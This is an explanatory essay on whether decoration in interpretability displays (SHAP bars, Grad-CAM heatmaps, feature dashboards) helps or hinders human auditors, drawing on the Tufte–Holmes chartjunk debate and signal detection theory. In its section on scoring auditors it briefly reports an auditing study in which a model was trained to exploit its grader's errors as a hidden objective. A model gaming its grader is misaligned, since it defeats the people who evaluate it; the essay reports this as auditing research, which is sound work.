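# Does the chartjunk debate predict how decoration affects people who audit AI models through interpretability displays?

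## What auditors see, and what the chartjunk dispute is about

Interpretability research tries to explain how an AI model gets from its input to its output. Its tools turn numbers from inside a model into displays such as heatmaps over photographs, ranked bars or shaded text. Auditors use these displays to decide whether a model has a fault that matters for safety. Anyone who builds such a tool also has to choose its colours, borders, icons and layout, and chart designers have disagreed about similar choices since the 1980s. Edward Tufte, who trained in statistics and political science, argued that decoration gets in the reader's way, and coined the word chartjunk for ink that tells the viewer nothing new. The illustrator Nigel Holmes, whose charts Tufte attacked, replied that magazine readers need a reason to stop at a chart. Decoration here means any part of a display that a designer could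 remove or restyle without changing the values it shows.

### Scores for the parts of an input

A feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. The part may be a pixel, a word or a column in a table. Take an invented lender whose model estimates the chance that an applicant will default. The model's average estimate, its baseline, is 0.30. For one applicant the estimate is 0.62, and an attribution method divides the difference of 0.32 among the five columns of the application form:

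| Input column | Score |
|---|---|
| Missed payments | +0.21 |
| Postcode | +0.14 |
| Existing debt | +0.06 |
| Age of account | −0.02 |
| Income | −0.07 |

Missed payments raised this estimate the most, and income lowered it a little. An auditor would probably look closely at the postcode, because postcodes can be a proxy for ethnicity, and a lending model that relies on them may be discriminating.

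SHAP is a popular way to compute such scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Roughly, the method starts with every column unknown, reveals the columns one at a time, records how far each one moves the prediction, and averages the results over all possible orders. The scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline, as they do in the table. *Privacy-Preserving Model and Preprocessing Verification for Machine Learning* (2025) shows the usual presentation: columns in descending order of impact, with red for a push upwards and blue for a push downwards. A designer chooses the colours, but scores such as the +0.14 are calculated from the model.

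Styling cannot correct a bad score, though. *The Explanation Game* (2019) describes a simple model for which SHAP gives substantial credit to an input column that does not affect the model's output. An auditor could read a display of these scores correctly and still wrongly believe that the model relies on that column.

### From a layer's activations to a coloured overlay

For images, the attribution is usually a saliency map, a picture the same size as the input that shows how important each pixel was. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. In the first, a network correctly detects a train, and the red on the map follows the rails underneath it. In the second, the network detects a train where there is none, and the red falls on something that looks like a rail. The network may have learned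 to recognise trains by their track, and an auditor who noticed this would have found a fault.

Grad-CAM, a widely used method from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), makes such a map for convolutional networks, which are image models that slide small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern appears. In the last convolutional layer of VGG, a standard image classifier, each grid has 14 × 14 cells.

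First, the user runs the photograph through the network and picks a class *c*, say "tiger cat". The program keeps the grids, written *A*ᵏ for filter *k*, and the raw score *y*ᶜ for the class. Next it computes the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every grid, which is how much the score would rise if the activation in that cell rose slightly. It averages these gradients over the *Z* cells of a grid (196 in VGG) to get one weight per filter:

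αₖᶜ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂*y*ᶜ/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the grids, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces every negative result with zero, an operation with the name ReLU:

*L*ᶜ = ReLU( Σₖ αₖᶜ *A*ᵏ )

Suppose there were only two filters, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. In a cell over the cat's face, where their activations are 3 and 1, the weighted sum is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. In a cell over a dog beside it, where the activations are 0 and 4, the sum is −0.8. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative sums to zero because those cells probably belong to other classes in the picture.

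This leaves a coarse grid of 196 numbers. To make an overlay, the program stretches the grid to the size of the photograph, filling in the gaps by interpolation, then turns the numbers into colours and lays them half-transparent over the image. VGG normally takes images 224 pixels square, so each number covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels, and the smooth overlay looks much more precise than the numbers behind it.

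Colours can also mean different things in different maps. In one figure, Selvaraju and colleagues use red for a high class score in their own maps, but blue marks evidence for the class in the maps from a rival method beside them. In the train pictures from Alqaraawi and colleagues, blue marks evidence against the class. Grad-CAM's ReLU step removes evidence against the class, so blue at the bottom of its colour scale means only "little or nothing here". Designers don't have to use a heatmap. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) shows the same map as a heatmap, as contour lines, and as a mask that hides everything below a threshold.

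### Activation maps and feature dashboards

The grids *A*ᵏ are themselves activation maps. An activation map shows where in an input, or on which inputs, an internal unit of a model responds strongly, regardless of what the model outputs. The first kind looks much like a saliency map. The second is often a set of example inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for instance, presents a unit as a 3 × 3 grid of images with their activation strengths, and pairs one such grid with the description "spiders on a spider web". The nine images show a viewer what activates the unit, but not whether the unit influences the model's decisions.

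A feature dashboard gathers this kind of evidence about one internal feature on a single screen. "Feature" here means a unit inside the model rather than a column of the input. Researchers usually extract these units with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into parts that are easier to interpret. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets visitors search more than 50 million of these units and similar objects. Its page for one feature in Google's Gemma 2 model shows two machine-written labels, one of them just "dashboard". The page also lists the words the feature makes more likely ("Dashboard" leads, at 2.17) and less likely, and gives an activation density of 0.003%, or about three in every 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The feature's layer alone has 131,072 features. Other dashboards add a histogram of activation values, a box for trying out one's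 own text, or examples of text that activate the feature. To mark the active words in such examples, *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts a coloured line under each token, while *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shades the token itself, more strongly where the feature fires more strongly, though both styles could show the same numbers.

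### What an auditor decides, and how to score it

An auditor looks at many displays and has to say which of them reveal a fault in the model. To measure how well people do this, experimenters need to know the right answers, so they usually plant the fault. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that graded it, and four other teams, who did not know this, tried to find out what was wrong. One team found the fault by browsing features, shown as rows of text with darker shading for stronger activity. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls such exercises auditing games and warns that success with planted faults may not carry over to faults that arise naturally. AI agents now play these games too. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), agents investigated 56 models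 with planted behaviours and had trouble telling which entries in a long list of features were relevant. The chartjunk dispute concerns human readers, so "auditor" here means a person.

An experimenter needs two rates to score auditors. The hit rate *H* is the share of faulty displays that the auditor flags, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of sound displays that the auditor flags by mistake. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain why the hit rate is not enough on its own, using the case of people who watch a screen for rare targets. An auditor who flags every display, for example, catches every fault but also flags every sound display.

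Signal detection theory turns these into two separate measures. Imagine that each display gives the auditor some amount of evidence for a fault. Faulty displays give more on average, but the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, or d-prime, is the distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations. The response criterion, *c*, is the point at which the auditor starts saying "fault", counted from halfway between the peaks. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a neuroscience paper, gives the standard formulas:

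d-prime = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is about 0.84. A positive *c* means the person leans towards "no fault".

Suppose an auditor sees 50 faulty displays and 50 sound ones, and flags 40 of the faulty ones and 5 of the sound ones. Then *H* = 0.80 and *F* = 0.10. Since *z*(0.80) is about 0.84 and *z*(0.10) is about −1.28, d-prime is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, and *c* is −½ (0.84 − 1.28), or about 0.2. This auditor tells the two kinds apart well and is slightly reluctant to flag a display.

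Suppose a designer puts a red warning border around every panel, and the same auditor then flags 45 of the faulty displays and 10 of the sound ones. The auditor has caught five more faults, so the border would look like a success in a study that counted only hits. But *H* is now 0.90 and *F* is 0.20, so d-prime is still about 2.1, and only *c* has changed, from 0.2 to −0.2. The border has made the auditor more willing to say "fault" about any display, but no better at telling a faulty model from a sound one. A manager could have achieved the same effect by asking the auditor to be more suspicious. The change may still be worthwhile if missing a fault does much more harm than a false alarm.

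The measures work poorly when false alarms are very rare. At *F* = 0 the formula fails because *z*(0) is minus infinity, so researchers apply a small correction to the counts. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out a worse problem. If false alarms are near zero from the start, a drop in hits could come from poorer sensitivity or greater caution, and researchers cannot tell which from the data.

### Tufte against Holmes

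Tufte introduced the word chartjunk in 1983, in *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information*, where he also urged designers to raise the data-ink ratio, the share of a graphic's ink that shows data. He mostly meant non-pictorial clutter. In the passages that Few (2011) reprints in *The Chartjunk Debate*, Tufte complains of overly busy grid lines, excess tick marks and the debris of computer plotting. In *Envisioning Information* (1990), he ridiculed a chart that Holmes had drawn for *Time* magazine, which many teaching pages, including *Chart junk and data ink*, still reproduce. Titled "Diamonds were a girl's best friend", it plots the price of diamonds along a woman's leg in a fishnet stocking. Tufte thought the decoration showed contempt for the reader, and asked "who would trust a chart that looks like a video game?" He also objected that the chart mixed up the price of diamonds with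 general inflation, a mistake that removing the decoration would not fix.

Holmes answered that Tufte had the wrong reader in mind. In *Crashing through the type*, Holmes (2011) recalled that the general reader of *Time* was busy and "needed to be enticed", above all into business stories that might sound dull. He told PolicyViz, a data visualisation podcast, that his readers were leafing through a weekly they were going to throw away, and that they wrote "tons of letters" praising his charts. He admitted that some of his graphics were overloaded, and said he would not "mess about" at all in an academic paper. In Visualising Data's *Six questions with… Nigel Holmes* (2015), he said he would now use less illustration because readers have become more sophisticated.

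For years neither camp had much evidence. Then Bateman, Mandryk and colleagues found, in *Useful Junk?*, that people recalled more of Holmes's charts than of plain versions after two to three weeks, which supported his side. But auditors differ from the readers both camps had in mind. They don't need decoration to draw them to a display, because looking is their job, although that job may get harder to do well after two hundred heatmaps in a day. They also have to detect problems in a model, which is a different task from taking in a message that a designer has already chosen.

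A fair test would therefore show auditors the same attribution values in a plain and a decorated version, and compare d-prime, with *c* alongside it. Tufte's objection about inflation would not apply, since it concerns the data. The test would measure whether decoration changes how well an auditor finds faults.

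## What counts as decoration in an interpretability display

An experimenter who wants to compare a plain display with a decorated one first has to decide which parts are decoration. One influential approach is to count ink. Tufte, in *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information*, defines data-ink as the core of a graphic that nobody can erase without losing information, and from it the data-ink ratio:

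data-ink ratio = data-ink ÷ total ink in the graphic

Non-data-ink, such as a frame or a grid, shows no numbers. Redundant data-ink repeats a number shown elsewhere in the graphic. Tufte's example is a shaded bar with its value printed on top, which gives the same height six times: in the left edge, the right edge, the shading, the top line, the position of the number and the number itself. He advised designers to erase both kinds of ink, "within reason".

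### Working out the ratio for a bar chart

Suppose a designer draws the lender's five attribution scores as a bar chart. The bars take up 600 pixels, the axis and labels 200, the gridlines 400, and a paper-like background texture 800. If only the bars count as data-ink, the data-ink ratio is 600/2,000 = 0.30. Removing the gridlines and texture reduces the total to 800 pixels and raises the ratio to 600/800 = 0.75. Also removing the axis and labels would raise it to 1.00, but readers could no longer tell which bar shows the postcode's score.

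Tufte redesigned a textbook chart that plotted a property of the chemical elements behind 63 dark grid marks. He erased the marks and part of the frame, which raised the data-ink ratio from below 0.6 to about 0.9 and made it easier to see that several elements did not fit the theoretical curves. An auditor looks for misfits of this kind. Tufte kept the curves because the dots were hard to organise without them.

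The data-ink ratio depends heavily on what one counts as data-ink, though. Tufte counted the species' names in a scatterplot of organisms from bacteria to sequoias. If the column names in the lender's chart also count, and they take up 120 of the 200 pixels not already counted as data-ink, the cleaned-up version scores 720/800 = 0.90. A stricter reader could object that a solid bar is mostly redundant, since its end alone gives the score. If only a 10-pixel line at the end of each bar counts, the same chart scores 50/800, or about 0.06. McGurgan, Fedoroksaya and colleagues (2021) remark in *Graph Design* that it is unclear how anyone could calculate the ratio accurately, and that Tufte estimated it.

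### Why the ratio fails for heatmaps

Tufte thought that maximizing the data-ink ratio was reasonable advice for perhaps two-thirds of statistical graphics. Saliency maps are among the remaining graphics, for which he thought the ratio was ill-defined or inappropriate.

In a heatmap, every coloured pixel changes when the scores change, so almost all the ink is data-ink. Scores between 0 and 1 could be shown on a colour scale that runs steadily from white to dark red, or on one that jumps from blue to red at the midpoint. On the second scale, 0.49 and 0.51 look like opposites, while 0.51 and 0.95 look nearly the same. This could easily mislead an auditor, but both heatmaps have a data-ink ratio close to 1.

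The strict way of counting is equally unhelpful, because it also gives both colour scales the same ratio. A Grad-CAM overlay on a 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels but is generated from only 196 numbers. One pixel per number would be enough to carry the information, so the ratio is 196/50,176, or about 0.004.

Tufte's definition doesn't settle whether the photograph under the overlay counts as data, because the photograph changes with the input but not with the scores. When the overlay tints a quarter of the picture and leaves the rest clear, the data-ink ratio is 1 if the photograph counts as data and 0.25 if it counts as background. For an audit, it makes more sense to call it data. In the train example from Alqaraawi and colleagues, the red patch meant something only because the viewer could see rails under it.

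The ratio would give odd results as a rule for interpretability tools. A team that required a ratio of at least 0.7 would reject the lender's chart for its gridlines and texture but accept a heatmap with any colour scale. If the team counted photographs as background, a designer could raise the ratio from 0.25 to 1 by tinting the rest of the picture pale blue, which would make the photograph harder to see. The ratio is still a useful reminder to check the frames, grids and textures of a bar chart or feature dashboard, but it can't rank one saliency map against another.

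### Objections to Tufte's definition

According to McGurgan and colleagues, the statistician John Tukey, who invented the boxplot, called the data-ink ratio a "dangerous idea" and argued that relying on it too much would produce the busy, distracting graphs Tufte wanted to prevent. Tufte's version of the boxplot shows how this can happen. In a standard boxplot, a box marks the middle half of a set of values, and lines run from it towards the extremes. Tufte's version leaves out the box. This saves ink, but the remaining marks no longer look like one object, and viewers instead group the medians of unrelated samples together.

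McGurgan and colleagues showed seven faculty members at the Rochester Institute of Technology versions of a bar graph and a boxplot with low, medium and high data-ink ratios. Most preferred a ratio in the middle, and all but one found the stripped-down boxplot hard to read. The evidence is weak because the interviews collected opinions and did not test how accurately anyone read the graphs. Two of the seven also appear, from their initials, to be co-authors of the paper. But the point that non-data-ink can help group related elements probably applies to feature dashboards, where a thin border keeps each text example together with its activation value. Without the border, an auditor might match a value to the wrong text.

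Tukey's aims for graphics differed from Tufte's. The aims in Tukey (1990), *Data-Based Graphics*, include strong and immediate impact and "planning to show phenomena, not numbers". For the lender, the number is +0.14, and the phenomenon would be that the postcode raises the estimated risk for applicants across a whole district. A designer might need extra ink, such as a reference line or a grouping, to make that visible.

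Few, who also criticised the experiment by Bateman and colleagues, agrees with much of what Tufte said but thinks his definition of chartjunk is too broad. Few doesn't consider an element junk if it meaningfully supports a chart's message, and he thinks an embellishment that represents data, even metaphorically, can count as data-ink. He also says embellishment can help by drawing attention to the items that deserve it.

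This works well for a magazine chart, whose designer knows the message. It is harder to apply to an audit, because the display's designer doesn't yet know whether the model has a fault, or where. A bold outline around the postcode bar supports the message if the postcode is the problem, but distracts the auditor if the fault is in how the model treats the age of an account.

People who make charts professionally don't agree on a definition either. Parsons and Shukla (2020), in *Data Visualization Practitioners' Perspectives on Chartjunk*, interviewed 20 of them. Some used "chartjunk" to mean distortions of the data and some to mean anything extra, while others included animation and interaction. One objected to the term, asking "who argues for junk?" Most wanted a balance that depended on the context, and one was happy with "data art" but would question it in a business dashboard. Their reasons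 for decorating or not decorating often had little to do with readers. Some said they couldn't draw, and others mentioned personal style, a company's branding or what clients expected. Only one of the 20 referred to any specific academic work on the subject. So an interpretability tool's appearance is weak evidence that its designers found that appearance effective.

*VizBelle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a catalogue of embellishment techniques, defines embellishment as anything a designer can remove and still leave the basic data showing. It sorts the embellishments found in 361 graphics into 64 techniques. But the list includes colour, gradients, transparency and magnification alongside icons, clip-art and photographs, and some of these can carry data. One of the six designers interviewed for the paper described a colour gradient as an intuitive way to show rank. In a heatmap, colour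 is the only thing that shows the scores, so a designer couldn't remove it and still leave the data showing.

### Ornament, redundancy, encoding and processing

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for four different things:

| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ornament | Carries no data | The paper texture behind the lender's chart |
| Redundant encoding | Repeats a value that the display already shows | Red on bars that already point to the right |
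| Choice of encoding | Sets which colour, length or opacity stands for which value | A heatmap in shades of grey instead of red and blue |
| Processing | Alters the values before anyone sees them | Smoothing, clipping or thresholding a saliency map |

Ornament, redundant encoding and choice of encoding count as decoration because they leave the values unchanged. Processing, such as smoothing, is excluded because it changes them. If one group of auditors saw a raw map and another saw a smoothed one, a difference in d-prime between the groups could come from the different values rather than the styling.

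Asking whether a rule connects a mark to the data helps separate ornament from redundant encoding. *Understanding Visualization* (2013) uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them, to define chartjunk as marks that no such rule produces. One example is a scatterplot with a face added to show the trend. Tufte would count the face as redundant chartjunk, but the narrower definition excludes it because it conveys information about the data.

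A warning icon's category depends on what triggers it. If the tool puts the same triangle on every panel, the triangle is ornament. If the triangle appears whenever a score passes 0.10, and the score is printed next to it, it is redundant encoding, although it also suggests a cutoff between "fault" and "no fault". If it comes from a separate calculation, such as a check on whether postcode predicts ethnicity, it adds new data, so it isn't decoration.

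The role of a red tint also depends on where it is used. In a heatmap, red can encode high scores. On the lender's bars, red repeats the direction, because the bars already point right to show an upward push. A red background behind the whole panel encodes nothing, so it is ornament.

Tufte's rule is that a graphic should not show more information-carrying dimensions than the data have. Adding depth to the lender's five bars breaks this rule because the depth represents nothing, so it is decoration. But a saliency map has three dimensions (horizontal position, vertical position and score), so a 3D surface that shows the score as height follows the rule. The surface is a way to encode the data rather than decoration, though it may be a poor one because a tall peak can hide whatever is behind it.

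A cartoon beside a feature is harder to classify. A mascot that appears on every page of a dashboard is ornament, but a drawing of a spider next to a feature labeled "spiders on a spider web" repeats the label, so it is redundant encoding. The label may have been generated automatically, however, and could be wrong. If the feature responds to any thin radiating lines, the drawing repeats the label's error in a form that an auditor will find harder to ignore.

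### Processing that looks like styling

A smoothed map may look like a tidier drawing of the same scores, but the scores have changed. The usual method comes from *SmoothGrad* (2017), by Daniel Smilkov and colleagues. The program makes *n* copies of the image, adds random noise to each, computes a saliency map *M* for every copy and averages the maps:

*M*smooth(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *M*(*x* + noiseᵢ)

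Suppose a pixel scores 0.9 in the original image, but 0.7, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 in four noisy copies. The smoothed map gives it the average of the four copies, 0.3. There is a good argument for preferring this number. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) explains that the gradients in a deep network can vary widely between images that look identical to a person and that the model classifies in the same way. Averaging, which the paper does over about 50 copies, filters out this variation and keeps what is stable. But an auditor can't tell whether the smoothed map is a better measurement by looking at how clean it is.

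Developers sometimes openly adjust a display partly for its looks. The documentation of a Grad-CAM software library, *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, has a section on smoothing "to get nice looking CAMs". One option combines maps from flipped, brighter and darker versions of the image, which takes six times as long and centres the map better on the objects. This is reassuring if the model really uses the objects. But if the model wrongly recognises trains by their rails, a developer who prefers maps centred on the train is rejecting evidence of that fault.

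Clipping is even easier to mistake for a style setting, because a designer can do it by choosing where the colour scale ends. *SmoothGrad* recommends capping scores at the 99th percentile, since a few extreme values can otherwise leave the map almost entirely black. Suppose a model relies on a watermark of 20 × 20 pixels, each with a score of 100, and no other pixel in the 224 × 224 image scores above 5. Without a cap, everything except the watermark is too dark to see. The watermark covers less than 1% of the image, so a 99th-percentile cap would be 5 at most. With a cap at 5, the rest of the image becomes visible, but the watermark is no brighter than any other pixel with a score of 5. An auditor would see that the watermark matters, but not that its pixels score at least twenty times as high as any others.

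Thresholding loses information at the other end of the scale. With a cutoff of 0.40, a score of 0.39 looks the same as zero.

Some methods also multiply each score by the brightness of its pixel. This makes the maps sharper, but *SmoothGrad* warns that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, because a black-and-white edge in the picture can produce an edge in the map even where the scores have none. Pixels with a value of zero never show up, so if zero means black, the map can't show that a model relied on a black object. The multiplication does make sense for measuring how much each pixel contributed to the total score. The raw gradient measures something different, which is another reason not to treat the multiplication as styling.

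### Synthetic pictures of a feature

An auditor can ask for the raw scores behind a saliency map, but a feature visualisation has no equivalent scores. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah and colleagues, distinguishes the method from attribution as one that generates examples of what a network, or part of one, responds to. The program usually starts from a random image, computes how each pixel should change to make a chosen unit respond more strongly, changes the pixels slightly and repeats.

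Left to itself, this process tends to produce images that activate the unit strongly but that no person can recognise. Researchers therefore add a prior, which is a preference for images that look natural. In a simple version, the program looks for the image *x* that maximises

*a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)

where *a* is the unit's activation, *R* is a penalty for looking unnatural and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Say that a patch of coloured static has an activation of 10 and a penalty of 8, while a dog-like image has an activation of 7 and a penalty of 1. With λ = 0 the program prefers the static, by 10 to 7. With λ = 1 it prefers the dog, by 6 to 2. The auditor sees a dog, although the unit responds more strongly to the static.

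Part of the picture therefore comes from the network and part from the prior. The research project Explainable Intelligent Systems, in an essay also called *Feature Visualization*, argues that the prior's influence goes beyond any single penalty, because researchers kept a change to the procedure only if the new images made more sense to them. The prior isn't decoration in the sense used here, since removing it changes the information the display conveys. It is closest to processing, but there is no readable unprocessed version of the image for comparison.

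*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses real photographs as the prior. For a unit that stands for a class, such as a breed of dog, it takes 50 training images of that class. For a unit inside the network, it takes the image patches that activate the unit most. It then adjusts a random image until its activations in several layers have roughly the same distribution as those of the real images. This discourages the repeated eyes and textures that older methods produce.

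In robustness tests of the method, Görgün and colleagues mixed 20 images from outside the class into the reference set of photographs. CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures to words, then identified 47% of the resulting pictures correctly, down from 67%. The network under study still classified almost 100% of them correctly, so how recognisable a picture is depends a good deal on the reference photographs.

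In another experiment, Görgün and colleagues compared pictures made with and without weighting the activations by how relevant each one is to the network's decision. The weighted picture for the class "agaric" shows mainly the cap and the colour of the spore print, while the unweighted one shows more of the mushroom, including parts that the network apparently doesn't use. They describe this as a trade-off between a picture that people can interpret and one that is faithful to the model. An auditor would normally want the faithful one, because a model that ignores most of the mushroom might confuse two species.

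The main user study of VITAL had 58 participants and compared it with older methods. In one task, people saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture matched it. In another, they rated how well pictures of an internal unit matched the real patches that activate it. In the last, they described a picture in their own words with no hint, and a language model scored how close the description was to the class name. VITAL did best on all three. In the free descriptions, its median similarity score was more than 0.2 above the others', and its worst pictures scored about 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the other methods' worst.

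These results show that people can recognise what VITAL's pictures are meant to depict. Scoring pictures on this can be a mistake in an audit. If a network identifies huskies by the snow around them, a faithful picture would show snow. Participants would write "snow", and the picture would get a low score because "snow" is far from "husky", even though the picture had exposed the network's fault.

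A second study, with 42 participants, came closer to testing whether people understood the network. Participants predicted how changes to an image, such as covering part of it, would affect a unit. For internal units, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO (the strongest earlier method) and 87% with an older method. Görgün and colleagues did not plant a fault in either study or ask anyone to find one. The nearest thing to an audit finding was their own observation that the class "pineapple" relied on a unit for groups of fruit, which they took as a sign of overfitting. An auditor might have noticed the same thing from the real image patches they used as references.

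## The argument that decoration helps people remember

The case for decorating charts usually rests on memory, and runs roughly as follows:

1. People remember decorated charts better than plain ones.
2. What they remember includes the data.
3. They read decorated charts just as well.
4. So decoration helps readers.

Memory could matter in an audit, because someone who has looked through two hundred feature dashboards may need to remember days later what one of them showed. But the experiments behind the argument test two kinds of memory. Recognition is knowing that one has seen a chart before, while recall is reporting what it showed. A person can easily recognize a chart without being able to recall its content.

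### Holmes's charts after three weeks

Bateman and colleagues took 14 charts from one of Holmes's books and drew a plain grey version of each, with the same data, titles and labels. Twenty university students each saw half the charts in Holmes's style and half in the plain one. The results exclude the first two charts, which were practice. The students could look at each chart for as long as they liked while an experimenter asked what it was about, which categories and values it showed, what the trend was, and whether the chart's author was trying to convey a message.

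The experimenter scored each answer from 0 to 3. One chart, "Monstrous Costs", shows spending on election campaigns for the US House of Representatives as the teeth of a monster. A student who said only that the teeth get bigger every year would get 1 point for the trend. To score 3, the student had to say something like "spending rose by about 50 million dollars every two years from 1972 to 1982".

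The students did not know a memory test was coming. Ten of them played a game for five minutes and then recalled as many charts as they could. The other ten came back after two to three weeks. If a student had forgotten a chart, the experimenter read out its title and asked about it.

The table gives the p-value for each comparison between the two styles. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if decoration had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05. Holmes's charts did better in every comparison where the difference was significant.

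| Question | While looking | After five minutes | After two to three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | .412 | .124 | .015 |
| Categories and values | .185 | .129 | below .001 |
| Trend | .818 | .369 | .042 |
| Value message | .003 | .026 | .020 |

Decoration made no detectable difference to how well people described a chart's subject, categories or trend, either while looking at it or five minutes later. People described the decorated charts better only after the long gap.

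The recall results look a little stronger than they are, because Bateman and colleagues used one-tailed tests for them. A one-tailed test considers only a difference in the direction the researchers expect, which halves the p-value when the result goes that way. With ordinary two-tailed tests, the p-value for the trend would be about .084, which is not significant. Running four tests also makes a false positive more likely, so a cautious reader would require a p-value below .0125 on each. Only the result for categories and values meets that threshold. That result still supports the case for decoration, because categories and values are the part of a chart that critics expect people to forget.

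The last row of the table covers "value messages", which are judgements that a chart seems to convey, for instance that campaign spending is monstrous. People saw such messages more often in Holmes's charts at every stage. Bateman and colleagues think the pictures were meant to convey them, and remark that it is hard to imagine a monster on a chart of rising vaccination rates. Conveying a judgement may work well in a magazine, but a picture of this kind on a feature dashboard would suggest a verdict before the auditor had looked at the evidence.

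Bateman and colleagues qualified their findings by warning that people with limited time might look less at the data, and that decoration might do more harm in detailed analysis than in the high-level descriptions they asked participants for. They also thought designers of safety-critical systems, such as flight control, would probably prefer to show only the salient information. An audit often combines these conditions, with little time per display, close reading and a safety decision at the end.

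### The objections of Few and Gelman

Stephen Few complained that the experiment tested a very unusual kind of chart. Each of Holmes's charts makes one simple point, which the title usually reveals, and contains only a few numbers. Holmes is also a talented artist who tied each picture to the point. Few called the plain versions "plain ugly". Their bars were empty outlines, drawn with lines as heavy as the frame around them, and a line graph that crossed from positive to negative values had no line at zero. He redrew several of them to show what a good plain chart would look like.

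The statistician Andrew Gelman made a similar complaint in a blog post, *Is chartjunk really “more useful” than plain graphs?*, pointing to a pie chart with one wedge pulled out of the circle and a line chart whose axis should have gone down to zero. He allowed that bad charts with decoration might beat bad charts without it, but did not think this applied to good plain charts. He also objected that decoration limits how much information fits in a graph, though this didn't much matter to him for a sequence of five numbers.

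The criticism of the plain charts is fair, but it weakens the memory result less than the reading result. Few's redrawn bar charts would be easier to read than the originals, but they would still look much alike, which is probably part of why people forget plain charts. If the original plain charts were hard to read, though, a tie between the two styles doesn't show that Holmes's charts are as readable as good plain ones. Nobody tested Few's versions, so this remains a guess.

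Few also said that a sample of 20 students is too small to trust. The sample size again matters most for the finding of no difference, since a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. The students were also all between 18 and 40, and *Modeling and Measuring the Chart Communication Recall Process* (Arunkumar et al., 2025) notes that age and education play a significant role in what people recall. Even so, Few thought the findings were "probably true".

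Gelman's point about space is the most serious for interpretability tools. The lender's chart has five scores and could fit a cartoon, but a feature dashboard with a histogram, two lists of words and twenty text examples could fit one only if the designer removed some of the evidence.

One commenter under Gelman's post suspected that the pictures had only helped people remember a slogan. Both versions of the diamond chart had the same title, but only Holmes's showed a girl and some diamonds. The strong result for categories and values counts against this suspicion. One of the researchers replied that the advantage was significant for the theme and only "trending so for other features", and that the team made no claims about analysis. The first statement is weaker than what the published paper reports.

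### Recognising a chart after one second

A much larger experiment seemed to settle whether people remember decorated charts better. In *What Makes a Visualization Memorable?*, Borkin, Vo and colleagues (2013) collected thousands of charts from news sites, government bodies, scientific journals and an infographics site, and picked 410 as targets. They tested 261 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each image appeared for one second, with 1.4 seconds between images, and people pressed a key whenever they saw one for the second time. Targets reappeared after 91 to 109 other images, or about four minutes. The researchers later dropped 17 targets that were so long and thin that people confused them with each other.

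Each chart's score was its d-prime, which here measures how well people tell a repeated chart from a new one. Charts with a photograph, cartoon or other recognisable object averaged 1.93, and charts without one averaged 1.14. At a d-prime of 1.93, a viewer with no bias towards answering "repeat" or "new" would recognise 83% of repeated charts and mistake 17% of new ones for repeats. At 1.14, the figures would be 72% and 28%.

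Charts that Borkin and colleagues rated as having a low data-ink ratio averaged 1.81 for memorability, against 1.23 for those with a high ratio. The researchers had predicted the opposite. This comparison includes charts with pictures, so the pictures may explain part of the difference. Colour seems to have a separate effect. Among charts without pictures, those with seven or more colours scored 1.34 and those with one colour scored 1.00.

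These differences are large, but the experiment did not compare decorated and plain versions of the same chart. The decorated charts also had different topics, data and publishers. Infographics averaged 1.99 and government charts 0.86, and the infographics came from a site where designers compete for attention. Some of the advantage could therefore come from the charts' topics, or from government charts often sharing a template.

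Few reviewed the study in *Chart Junk*, on the website of his consultancy, Perceptual Edge. He argued that nobody can read a chart in one second, so the experiment could only show which features catch the eye and are remembered. Borkin replied in the comments that the aim was just to find out what makes a chart memorable, and hoped that later work on effectiveness would show why this was useful. Few is right about what the experiment measured. The paper itself describes the charts as tested "as images" and says that it did not study comprehension. It goes too far only in calling memorability "a general metric of the utility of information".

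Recognition would help an auditor notice that they had already checked a dashboard, but not remember what they had concluded about it.

### What people write down about a chart

The follow-up study, *Beyond Memorability* (Borkin, Bylinskii and colleagues, 2015), came closer to measuring recall. Thirty-three people each viewed about 100 charts, for ten seconds per chart, while a camera tracked their eyes. They then saw the same charts mixed with 100 new ones and pressed a key for those they recognised. Finally, they saw small, blurred versions of the charts they had recognised and wrote down everything they could remember about them. Three experts rated the descriptions from 0 to 3. To score a 3, a description had to include the topic, the kind of data, the main message and one further detail.

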